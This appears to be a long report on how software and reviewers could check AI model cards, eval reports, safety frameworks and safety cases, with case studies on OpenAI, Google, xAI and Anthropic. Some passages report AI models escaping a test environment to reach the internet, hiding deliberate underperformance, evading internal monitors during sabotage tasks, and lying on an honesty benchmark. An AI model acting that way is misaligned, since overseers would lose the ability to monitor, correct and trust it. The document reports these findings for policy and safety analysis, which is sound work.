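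McCaslin and colleagues tried to make the standard hard to satisfy with empty text. They asked whether the report describes the question-writers' experience in the field, for example, rather than "Does it describe how the test was developed?" Narrow questions like this should also suit an LLM judge. Developers may withhold hazardous details if they give those details to an independent body that vouches for them in the report.

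Only information in the report itself counts, so a developer gets no credit for details that appear only in a cited benchmark paper. Readers who follow such a citation often won't find much anyway. Reuel and colleagues found that the documentation of the median benchmark filled only 10.7% of the fields in their schema.

STREAM grades the reporting of a test, not the test itself. A report on a badly designed test can get full marks if it contains enough detail for an expert to see how bad the design is. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

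*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to three of the most detailed model reports of spring 2025, which cover OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had helped write STREAM, graded the reports by hand. Two of them independently graded most of the tests, all three settled the disagreements, and the companies could then object.

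They counted 23 criteria instead of 28, apparently because some are alternatives, such as those for human and for automatic grading. A program that flagged the Atlas's 23 and 36 would also flag this pair, incorrectly. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another 8 were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining 7, which included giving an example question, describing the elicitation in full, and stating what evidence would have overturned the developer's conclusion.

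Any single test met far fewer criteria than this combined total. The best-reported test in the Claude Opus 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of the 19 that applied. The companies could improve their reporting by copying one another. On a virology test that all three used, only Google gave labelled confidence intervals, but it left out the human scores that the other two included.

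### Two missing details that change the result

Those human scores make a large difference. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro report, the model did somewhat better than earlier Gemini models on each of six chemistry and biology tests. When Reed and colleagues added human expert scores from other publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the humans, who took a harder version of the test. Even so, scoring about as well as an expert suggests a very different level of risk from the ordinary progress that a reader could reasonably have inferred from the original report.

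The second example concerns the format of the same virology test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. When it tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier version had probably reached the limit of what it could measure, so it hid a real improvement in a skill that could help someone make a biological weapon. (OpenAI also used an early set of questions, which may account for part of the difference.)

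OpenAI's report stated the format, so it would have passed a presence check for that item, but it didn't explain what the format meant for the result. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI had no official version to compare its own with.

These reports are old for this field, and the companies wrote them before STREAM existed. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. But they had chosen three of the most detailed reports available, and some other companies had published no reports for their main models.

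### Hugging Face cards and the AI Act

In September 2026, a team at the University of Passau collected the public cards for models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face, about 4.2 million in total. Only 1,394 of them, or 0.033%, mentioned the EU AI Act, according to the team's study, *Studying AI Act Mentions*.

Even this simple search needed manual checking. It matched 2,000 cards, and two coders removed 606 because they were off topic or weren't in English. Most of the false matches in the study came from the abbreviation "AIA", which is also the international language code for Arosi, spoken in the Solomon Islands.

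Of the 1,012 model cards that mentioned the Act, 94% contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, typically a sentence or a short paragraph. Some owners claimed that their model complied, while others passed the responsibility to users. Few explained how compliance was achieved, so readers can't assess most of these claims.

Some claims were legally wrong. One owner argued that a model wasn't "general-purpose" because its training had used fewer operations than the Act's threshold of 10²³. The Act's definition has no such threshold. The number comes from non-binding European Commission guidelines. A model outside the definition can still have other duties that depend on its use.

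A card that doesn't mention the Act isn't necessarily deficient. The duties for high-risk systems haven't started, and free and open-source models without systemic risk need only a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. Developers may also keep their compliance records elsewhere. A checker that flagged every card that doesn't mention the Act would flag 99.97% of cards, many of them wrongly.

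*Studying AI Act Mentions* recommends that Hugging Face build an automatic check, similar to GitHub's security alerts. The check would first determine whether a model's owner has to report anything, and then look for the report. The first step is harder because it depends on facts such as the licence, which 27% of the models in Erfan and colleagues' sample lacked.

### Late, absent and outdated cards

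Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 as its most capable model. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that it still had no model card, in apparent violation of commitments Google made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google later published one, and the version Reed and colleagues graded dates from 27 June, three months after the launch.

Those commitments were voluntary, but California's SB 53 now requires a report by the release date for the models it covers. Software can compare the date of the card with the date of the release. A person still has to decide whether an update makes a model "substantially modified" and therefore requires a new report.

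Smaller developers often publish no card. About a third of the three million models on Hugging Face have none, and the Passau team counted a card as present if the file existed, regardless of its contents.

Outdated cards are harder to find because their text may look correct. Mamirov and colleagues write that developers rarely update documentation after major changes to their models, but they don't give an example. The advisory chatbot that Paul and Nandy studied is close to an example, since its documentation stayed the same while its answers got worse.

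### Which check would have caught each fault?

| Fault | Check | What the checker would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro had no card at launch | Presence | The release date |
| A third of Hugging Face models have no card | Presence | The list of files for each model |
| The Gemini report gave no human scores | Presence | A checklist that asks for them |
| No report gave an example question | Presence | A checklist that asks for one |
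| The Atlas text and table give different numbers of subsections | Consistency | A count of the table's rows |
| AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its training computation | Consistency | The previous year's disclosures |
| Owners claimed to comply with the AI Act without explaining how | Fulfilment | The Act, and a view of how much explanation it requires |
| An owner relied on a threshold that isn't in the Act | Fulfilment | The Act and the Commission's guidelines |
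| The chatbot's documentation no longer matched its behaviour | Truth | Access to the running system |
| The easier virology test hid o3's improvement over o1 | Sufficiency | Expert knowledge of the test, or results from the harder version |

Software could easily have found four of the ten faults by checking only whether information was present, but two of these checks depend on a checklist that includes the right details. A checker built from the section names in the original model card proposal would have passed the Gemini report because it contained metrics, even though it lacked the human scores. According to McCaslin and colleagues, Luca Righetti, who later helped write STREAM, pointed out in 2024 that model reports didn't always include human comparisons. STREAM turned such expert knowledge into specific criteria that a program can now apply to every new report.

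The virology result would probably have passed all the other checks. OpenAI had reported the test, the format and the scores, and there is no sign that any of them was false. An expert might have been suspicious that a new model scored exactly the same as its predecessor, but would have had to run the harder version on both models to confirm it.

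## Can a checker tell whether a company has followed its own safety framework?

STREAM and the transparency index compare a developer's documents with lists that outsiders wrote. Under California's SB 53, a checker can also use a list that the developer wrote, because large developers must follow their own published safety frameworks. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, already does this by hand. Its Watchtower dashboard tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent breaches of them. In 2026 the group twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, in February over the meaning of a clause and in September over something that OpenAI hadn't published.

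### GPT-5.3-Codex and "in conjunction with"

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyberattack tests.

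*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's complaint that a High rating required safeguards against misalignment and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. These safeguards protect against the model's own behavior, such as deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI did have safeguards against misuse by users.

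The rule comes from a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For each level of capability, one column describes the risks and the next lists the safeguards. For High cybersecurity capability, the two columns contain the following:

| Column | Contents |
|---|---|
| Associated risk | Cyberattacks become easier to automate and scale up. |
| | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that could bypass OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring could compromise its ability to manage all other risks. |
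| Safeguards | Security controls |
| | Misuse safeguards, if people outside the company will use the model |
| | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", with the condition "for large-scale internal deployment" |
| | Work on better cyberdefence |

Long-range autonomy means that a model can carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a serious cyberattack, without a person directing it. The words "in conjunction with" are in the risk column, and the safeguards column doesn't mention autonomy. The Midas Project takes the safeguards column as it stands, while OpenAI reads the two columns together:

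```
Midas Project:  if High cyber
                and large-scale internal use
                then require misalignment safeguards

OpenAI:         if High cyber
                and long-range autonomy
                and large-scale internal use
                then require misalignment safeguards
```

The two rules give different results only for a model that is High for cybersecurity but lacks long-range autonomy, which is how OpenAI describes GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was monitoring internal use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged in the system card that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report. OpenAI therefore broke its framework under the Midas Project's rule, but under its own rule it did not have to do more.

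The text gives OpenAI some support. The safeguards column's heading, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", suggests that each safeguard applies to a particular risk, and misalignment safeguards would do little to stop criminals from scaling up their attacks. But the entries in that column state their own conditions, such as "for large-scale internal deployment", and an autonomy condition would naturally have gone there too. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* had also described High and Critical as clear thresholds that "map to specific operational commitments".

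Another part of the framework has the same problem. In a separate table of capabilities that OpenAI is still studying, the row on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. Taken literally, a High rating alone is enough to require the report. But because the requirement is in the autonomy row, OpenAI could argue that it applies only to models that have autonomy.

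Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said on X that the documents didn't look ambiguous. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article setting out the Midas Project's case, reports that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion. All three were responding to the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predates it and so is probably better evidence of how an ordinary careful reader would take the clause. The post lists misalignment safeguards as a consequence of High cyber capability, but adds the word "probably". The stricter reading seems more natural, but the post's hedge suggests there was room for doubt before anyone had a reason to claim there was.

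OpenAI called the wording ambiguous in the system card, explained what it had meant, and promised to make this more explicit in future versions. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before releasing the model.

Even a checker who accepts OpenAI's reading has to find out whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, together with the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. Evidence from outside the company was mixed:

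- The security company Irregular found that the model completed none of its multi-stage attack scenarios and repeatedly lost the thread between stages (Irregular's *Model Evaluation*).
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours and at least 50 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).
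- The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI assumed that the model was High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of such autonomy. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about autonomy, both rules would have required the safeguards.

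Software could have found the High rating, the safeguard clause and OpenAI's admission about its monitoring. If an LLM judge had been asked only whether OpenAI had complied, it would have had to adopt one of the two rules and might not have mentioned the other. It would be more useful to ask the judge for every plausible reading and the verdict under each, then let a lawyer choose which reading to apply.

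### The missing tiers in GPT-6 Astra's system card

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its SB 53 framework. It covers four kinds of risk: cyber offense, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It defines three tiers of increasing danger for most of them.

The Midas Project complained in September that OpenAI had released the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without giving any of them a tier. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards don't mention the tiers. The Midas Project was most concerned about loss of control, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet.

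OpenAI said it was confident it complied with the law. It told Fortune that it shares its findings in system cards and safety frameworks, that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices align with particular legal requirements. The cards do rate the models under the Preparedness Framework, and Astra was the first to reach the framework's highest cybersecurity level, Critical.

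A text search can establish that the tiers are absent. Whether OpenAI had promised to publish them is less clear. Three passages in the Frontier Governance Framework bear on this:

1. OpenAI estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable".
2. When it decides whether to accept the remaining risk, it reviews the tiers "for each systemic risk category".
3. It records the results in a model report and publishes details "in system cards or in other reporting".

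OpenAI doesn't explicitly promise in any of these passages to print a tier in a system card. It might have assigned tiers and recorded them elsewhere, or decided that assigning them wasn't practicable. But the second passage has no practicability exception, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their assessment results. If a tier was the result of an assessment, a summary that omits it is hard to defend. OpenAI could settle much of this by stating whether it assigned the tiers and where it recorded them.

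The omission matters more for some risks than for others, because parts of the two frameworks have nearly identical definitions.

| Risk | Tiers defined? | What a reader can infer about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Yes | Tier 3, which has the same definition as Critical |
| CBRN | Yes | The tier for biology and chemistry, from Astra's rating in that category |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Nothing |
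| Loss of control | Yes, but mostly "exploratory" | No clear answer, because the Preparedness Framework has no matching category |

A program that required a tier in all four categories would be wrong about harmful manipulation, for which OpenAI has defined none. Forlini's article makes a similar mistake when it says OpenAI committed to a tier in all four. It also says each tier has its own mitigations, but the framework's tables contain only descriptions and examples.

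For loss of control, the system card contains relevant evidence but no conclusion. A model belongs in Tier 2 if, among other things, it can "reliably evade detection" across a variety of tests. OpenAI reported that Astra could hide deliberate underperformance and could sometimes evade internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. Someone has to decide whether evading detection sometimes, on certain tasks, counts as doing so reliably across a variety of tests, and OpenAI's staff are better placed to decide this than anyone who has only the card.

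The February clause didn't cause a problem this time. OpenAI wrote in Astra's card that the Preparedness Framework required safeguards for internal use because of the model's cyber capabilities and its ability to act autonomously. Since both conditions were present, safeguards were required under both the Midas Project's rule and OpenAI's.

### What the Attorney General has done

Only California's Attorney General can sue under SB 53. In February the Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. At the end of September it served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of an investigation into a security incident involving Hugging Face (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The office said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance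 with California law.

In mid-November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. According to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also mentions deceptive safety claims.

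A court could decide whether OpenAI endangered the public without ruling on the safeguards column or the missing tiers. No court has yet ruled on either of the Midas Project's complaints, so a toolmaker has no precedent to build into a checker.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

OpenAI's frameworks are more specific than most. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies for the nonprofit SaferAI. Its 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing risks, treating risks, and governance. A framework is scored from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject. A firm commitment such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider".

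| Company | Overall | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Governance (49%) | Analysing risks (21%) |
| OpenAI | 33% | Treating risks (38%) | Analysing risks (28%) |
| G42 | 24% | Governance (38%) | Identifying risks (17%) |
| Meta | 21% | Analysing risks (27%) | Governance (15%) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Treating risks (27%) | Governance (12%) |
| Microsoft | 18% | Treating risks (28%) | Identifying risks (7%) |
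| Amazon | 18% | Treating risks (23%) | Identifying risks (11%) |
| xAI | 16% | Identifying risks (22%) | Treating risks (5%) |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Governance (23%) | Analysing risks (11%) |
| Magic | 11% | Analysing risks (14%) | Treating risks (8%) |
| Naver | 10% | Governance (18%) | Identifying and analysing risks (7% each) |
| Cohere | 8% | Treating risks (12%) | Analysing risks (5%) |

The low scores partly reflect a deliberately demanding standard, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. But a company could score 54%, three times the median of 18%, by adopting the best existing practice on every criterion.

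The commitments are often too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept them, which is the most important finding for a checker. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Many companies reserved the right to act "as appropriate" on matters as serious as pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final decision. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) go further in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They argue that OpenAI's framework guarantees no mitigation practices at all, in which case almost nothing OpenAI did could clearly break it.

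These grades measure what companies wrote, not what they did. A company with detailed promises and poor follow-through can outscore a careful one that publishes little. The grading also required judgement. One researcher scored the three groups of criteria on risks and another scored governance, then two others reviewed all the scores until few disagreements remained. This helps consistency but doesn't show how often people grading alone would agree. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores, so readers can check them.

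Numerical commitments are easier to check, but they can still be disputed. In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. A one-line program would have caught this, but xAI replied that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding, so the dispute became about the rule's scope. Gallagher then reports an "honesty rate" of 49% for a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, and places it just below the threshold. That makes sense only if 49% is the rate of lying, and a program that used the label as written would get the comparison backwards.

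Google promised new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", but it gave no numerical threshold. In February 2026 it updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Most people would call that a material increase. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied, and later added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. This led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model, but outsiders can't confirm this from the documents.

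### Commitments that change

A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by removing it. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds that the final version left out. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released a month before the final version, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the company's core commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. The Future of Life Institute has urged Anthropic to restore the commitment and to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

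Software can easily find such deletions by comparing two versions line by line, and it can check whether a change log mentions them. A person has to judge whether the company had a good reason. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a change log and a justification, outsiders can't easily tell sensible adaptation from a weakened commitment.

A checker needs accurate copies of the documents it compares. ConductAtlas' *Tiered Model Risk Classification System*, an entry in an online tracker of company policies, describes OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework as having four tiers and a "critical" class, but the actual framework has three tiers and no such class. The tracker withdrew its latest copy of the framework in October 2026 because the tracker had captured the wrong document, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework*. A checker that relied on the entry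 would have looked for a "critical" rating in Astra's card and found one that belongs to the Preparedness Framework.

Comparing versions of one document also misses commitments that a company leaves out of a new one. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations. She argues that the framework is so easy to follow that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it.

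OpenAI's two documents differ in a similar way. Tier 2 for cyber offense in the Frontier Governance Framework closely matches the definition of High in the Preparedness Framework, but a general commitment to "appropriate safety mitigations" replaces the list of required safeguards. The document that OpenAI now designates as its framework under SB 53 therefore lacks the clause at the centre of the February dispute. OpenAI states that the two frameworks together describe its practices, so a lawyer might argue that the older clause still counts. A program that compared only successive versions of either document would not flag this question.

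### Why developers want flexible wording

Developers have reasonable arguments for keeping some discretion in their frameworks. Precise commitments, like precise laws, can go out of date. Nobody yet knows how to measure some of these risks, and OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic for this reason. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, also cited competition, telling TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while its rivals were "blazing ahead".

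Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, argues that if crossing a threshold forces a company to stop while its competitors continue, its staff come under "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but a strict rule can still make the measurements it depends on less trustworthy.

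This is a good reason to be careful about automatic pauses, but a weaker reason for vague wording. GPT-5.3-Codex's release depended on OpenAI's conclusion that the model lacked long-range autonomy, even though the clause was open to dispute. Before each release, a company could publish which clauses it thinks apply, how it reads them and what evidence it relied on, while still keeping its discretion. Software could check that this record was published before the release. Had OpenAI done this, the Midas Project could have challenged its reading of the framework before people were using the model.

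## Can software check a safety argument?

A developer can follow its own safety framework exactly and still release a dangerous model if the framework's thresholds are too lenient. A safety case has to argue that the thresholds are strict enough, so whoever checks it must judge its reasoning as well as its facts and promises. Software can reliably check the layout of an argument. Once somebody has translated the argument into formal logic, software can also test whether the conclusion follows from the premises. But neither check would have caught most of the mistakes researchers have found in real safety arguments. Language models might catch some of them, though the studies so far are small and use models that are now old.

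### Goals, strategies and solutions

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, describe as the most used graphical notation for such arguments. It has three main elements:

| Element | Label | Shape | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | G | Rectangle | A claim |
| Strategy | S | Parallelogram | The reasoning that links a claim to the claims below it |
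| Solution | Sn | Circle | Evidence |

Arrows run from each claim to whatever supports it. Other elements record assumptions, justifications and context, such as which version of a model the argument covers. A hollow diamond under a goal means the author hasn't developed that goal yet. An extension of the notation lets reviewers add defeaters, which are reasons to doubt part of the argument. For Osprey-2, the invented chat model, a defeater might be that the model scored 12% on the biology misuse test only because it refused to answer.

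The GSN standard sets out four stages of review, building on work by the safety engineer Tim Kelly:

1. Argument comprehension: the reviewer identifies the claims, the evidence and the links between them.
2. Well-formedness: the reviewer looks for structural errors, such as circular arguments, claims without support and evidence with no clear role.
3. Expressive sufficiency: the reviewer asks whether the wording is complete and unambiguous. Osprey-2's case, for example, would have to define "meaningful help".
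4. Argument criticism and defeat: the reviewer judges whether the premises are convincing enough together, and looks for defeaters.

Each stage takes more thought and more knowledge of the field than the one before. Even the first stage can be exhausting when the case is large. The safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to find the argument in that much material may comment mainly on its presentation.

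### What a program can find in the tree

Suppose Osprey-2's developer expands its safety case into the file below. Each line gives an element's label, its text and, after the arrow, the labels of the elements that support it.

```
G1   Osprey-2 does not pose an unacceptable risk       <- S1
S1   Argue that the model lacks the ability            <- G2, G3
G2   A model below 20% cannot give meaningful help     <- G4
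G3   Osprey-2 scores below 20%                         <- Sn1
G4   The 20% threshold is strict enough                <- G2
G3   The testers got the model's best performance      <-
Sn1  Test report
```

A short program can find three faults here without understanding a word of the text.

- **Duplicate label.** The program keeps a list of the labels it has read and reports the second G3. Until somebody renames it, the program can't tell which G3 the strategy refers to. Suppose the developer changes it to G5 and adds G5 to the strategy's list.
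- **Claim without support.** The program looks for goals with nothing after the arrow and reports G5.
- **Loop.** The program starts at G1 and follows the arrows, remembering its path. It goes through S1, G2 and G4, arrives back at G2, and reports a loop.

The loop is a real flaw. The developer argues that models below 20% can't help because the threshold is strict enough, and that the threshold is strict enough because models below it can't help. Citing a record of how biologists chose the threshold would fix this. But the developer could also remove the loop by citing a memo that repeats G2 in different words. The reasoning would still be circular, but the program would find nothing wrong.

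### A valid argument with a false premise

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. It is sound if it is valid and its premises really are true. The core of Osprey-2's case is valid:

- Any model that scores below 20% cannot give meaningful help with a biological weapon.
- Osprey-2 scores below 20%.
- Therefore, Osprey-2 cannot give meaningful help with a biological weapon.

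Suppose the true score is 21% and somebody swapped the digits, as in Osprey-2's faulty model card. The argument is unsound but would still pass every structural test, because the labels and links are the same whichever score is right. A checker has to compare the claim with the test report to find the error.

Many safety arguments aren't valid in this strict sense. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* describes a typical one, in which engineers conclude that they manage all the hazards because they searched adequately for hazards and manage every one they found. If an unidentified hazard caused an accident, the conclusion would be false even though both premises were true. The engineers could make the argument valid by claiming to have found every hazard, but then the doubt would apply to that premise instead.

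### Translating claims into logic

Structural checks do not cover what the claims mean. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) tries to capture some of the meaning by translating a case into logic. It uses Assurance 2.0, a method of writing assurance cases that emphasises deductive steps and an active search for defeaters. Its main example is a case for the software of ArduCopter, an open-source drone.

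The author of the case first splits each claim into an object, a property and an environment. "ArduCopter Software is fit for purpose in its Intended Environment" has the software as its object, fitness for purpose as its property and the intended environment as its environment. An addition to the editing tool then turns arguments into rules, evidence into facts and the top claim into a question for a solver, a program that works out what follows from the rules and facts. In simplified form, Osprey-2's case would become:

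```
cannot_help(M)  if  scores_below_20(M)
low_risk(M)     if  cannot_help(M)
scores_below_20(osprey_2)

question: low_risk(osprey_2)?
```

The solver is "goal-directed", meaning it works backwards from the question. To show low risk, it must establish `cannot_help`, which requires a score below 20%. It finds such a score among the facts, so it returns yes and displays its chain of reasons.

The developer's original three claims left out the second rule and went straight from what the model can do to how much risk it poses. A human reader would probably have filled the gap without noticing. The solver would have failed to prove the conclusion, so the developer would have had to write down the missing step, where others could question it.

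Murugesan and colleagues use the solver for several kinds of check:

| Check | What the solver looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | A proof of the top claim, with no recorded defeater left unresolved | The drone's software is fit for purpose |
| Contradiction | Properties that people have declared incompatible | "No vulnerabilities" and "residual security risks" |
| Adequacy | All the properties that a claim requires | A claim about testing needs both adequate coverage and passed tests |
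| Completeness | A property that every object of one type should have | Every assessment is complete, including the security assessment |

Answer set programming, the technique behind the solver, can treat a statement as false if it can't be proved, and can withdraw a conclusion when new information arrives. This suits safety cases, where a new defeater can overturn a claim that seemed settled. But the solver can only account for defeaters that somebody has recorded, so it will find none unresolved in a case where nobody looked for any.

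Murugesan and colleagues also discuss a small case meant to convince a father that a student called Tim is a safe driver. The case claims that Tim has had no accidents, but a testimonial mentions a minor one. It also omits the condition of Tim's car. A person would have to do most of the work of finding either problem. A solver could detect the contradiction only after somebody had translated that part of the testimonial, and the omission only after somebody had written a rule that such a case must cover the car.

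The team reports positive feedback from people who write and evaluate cases for aircraft and nuclear reactors, but the paper gives no count of the errors the solver found or missed. It reports that language models gave limited help with the translation.

### Errors that survive translation

Graydon uses an example in Prolog, a logic programming language, to show what can go wrong. The program contains two facts, that the Desert Bank is a bank and that a bank is next to a river, and a rule that gives anything that is a bank the same location. Prolog then proves that the Desert Bank is next to a river. The program uses one symbol for both meanings of "bank", which a person can tell apart.

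The same could happen to Osprey-2. The biologists who set the threshold might have taken "help" to mean complete instructions for making a pathogen, while the top claim also covers advice on buying equipment. If the translator uses `cannot_help` for both, the software will accept the proof even though the two meanings differ.

Graydon surveyed 20 papers that proposed formalising assurance arguments and found no substantial evidence of a benefit in any of them. Graydon also checked whether there was a problem for formalisation to solve, using an earlier study in which William Greenwell and colleagues found 45 faults of seven kinds in three real safety arguments. None of the seven kinds was strictly an error of logical form.

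| Fault | Number | What happens after translation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reasons for a claim | 16 | A rule can still connect the claim to those reasons |
| Misleading or ambiguous language | 10 | The ambiguity moves into the definitions of the symbols |
| Missing key evidence | 5 | The solver needs a rule stating which evidence is key |
| Red herrings | 5 | A rule can make an irrelevant premise count |
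| Hasty generalisation | 4 | A rule can assert that what is true of some is true of all |
| Wrong conclusion from the evidence | 3 | The solver blocks bad deductions but accepts false premises |
| Assuming that a whole has the properties of its parts | 2 | The solver doesn't know how the parts interact |

For example, a developer could write a rule that software meets its deadlines if people have reviewed the code and it has passed its unit tests. Neither reason shows that the software is fast enough, but the solver would apply the rule anyway.

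Three arguments are a small sample, and the checks in the ArduCopter study go beyond logical form. An expert who knows which evidence is essential can write an adequacy rule once, and the solver can apply it to every later version of the case. Such a rule could have caught some of the five omissions. Reusing rules this way would be especially useful to AI developers, who may have to update a safety case with each new model.

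John Rushby, who helped to develop Assurance 2.0, made a different argument for formalisation, that mechanical checks would leave experts more time for the parts that need judgement. Graydon thinks this is possible but wants researchers to measure it, because formalisation also has drawbacks. Fewer people can read a case written in logic, and if that causes more mistakes than the solver prevents, the system becomes less safe. Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019), who also work on machine-checked assurance cases, acknowledge that such cases are mainly for human readers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers checked the case's logical validity early on, then turned to the evidence and to counter-arguments.

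### 960 reviews by language models

A language model can read a case in ordinary English, so nobody has to translate it. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on all four stages of a GSN review. The models reviewed four published assurance cases, including one for a pump that delivers pain relief and one for part of Baidu's self-driving software. Each prompt gave a plain instruction, step-by-step instructions, or step-by-step instructions with a worked example. Running every combination five times produced 960 reviews.

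In each review, the model graded the case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). The models agreed little on the grades, although their averages all lay between 2.5 and 3.75. Fleiss' kappa ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, and in 9 of the 12 combinations of stage and prompt it was below zero, meaning that the models agreed less often than chance would predict.

These figures may exaggerate the disagreement, because Fleiss' kappa counts a 2 and a 3 as disagreeing just as much as a 1 and a 5. Four cases are also too few for a precise estimate. Even so, a regulator couldn't treat one model's grade as final when another model would often give a different one.

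The well-formedness reviews are the most informative, because some questions at that stage have definite answers. The pump's safety case uses each of the labels G3 to G7 more than once. The models generally found at least half of these duplicates, and GPT-4.1 listed all five in one review, but no model found all five every time.

One of these duplicates also caused a mistake at the comprehension stage. The pump's case has two goals labelled G3. The first, about giving too much of the drug, has no support, while the second, about giving too little, is supported. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both lacked evidence. Elsewhere, the models referred to elements that didn't exist and overlooked some undeveloped goals.

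The simple program that checked Osprey-2's tree would find every duplicate label and every goal without support, and give the same answer each time. A sensible tool would run that program first, then give the language model a tree with unique labels. That would probably have prevented Gemini's mistake.

A member of the research team also rated how informative, coherent and useful each review was, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The table shows the published ratings averaged over the four models and the two step-by-step prompts.

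| Stage | Informative | Coherent | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Well-formedness | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Expressive sufficiency | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Criticism and defeat | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

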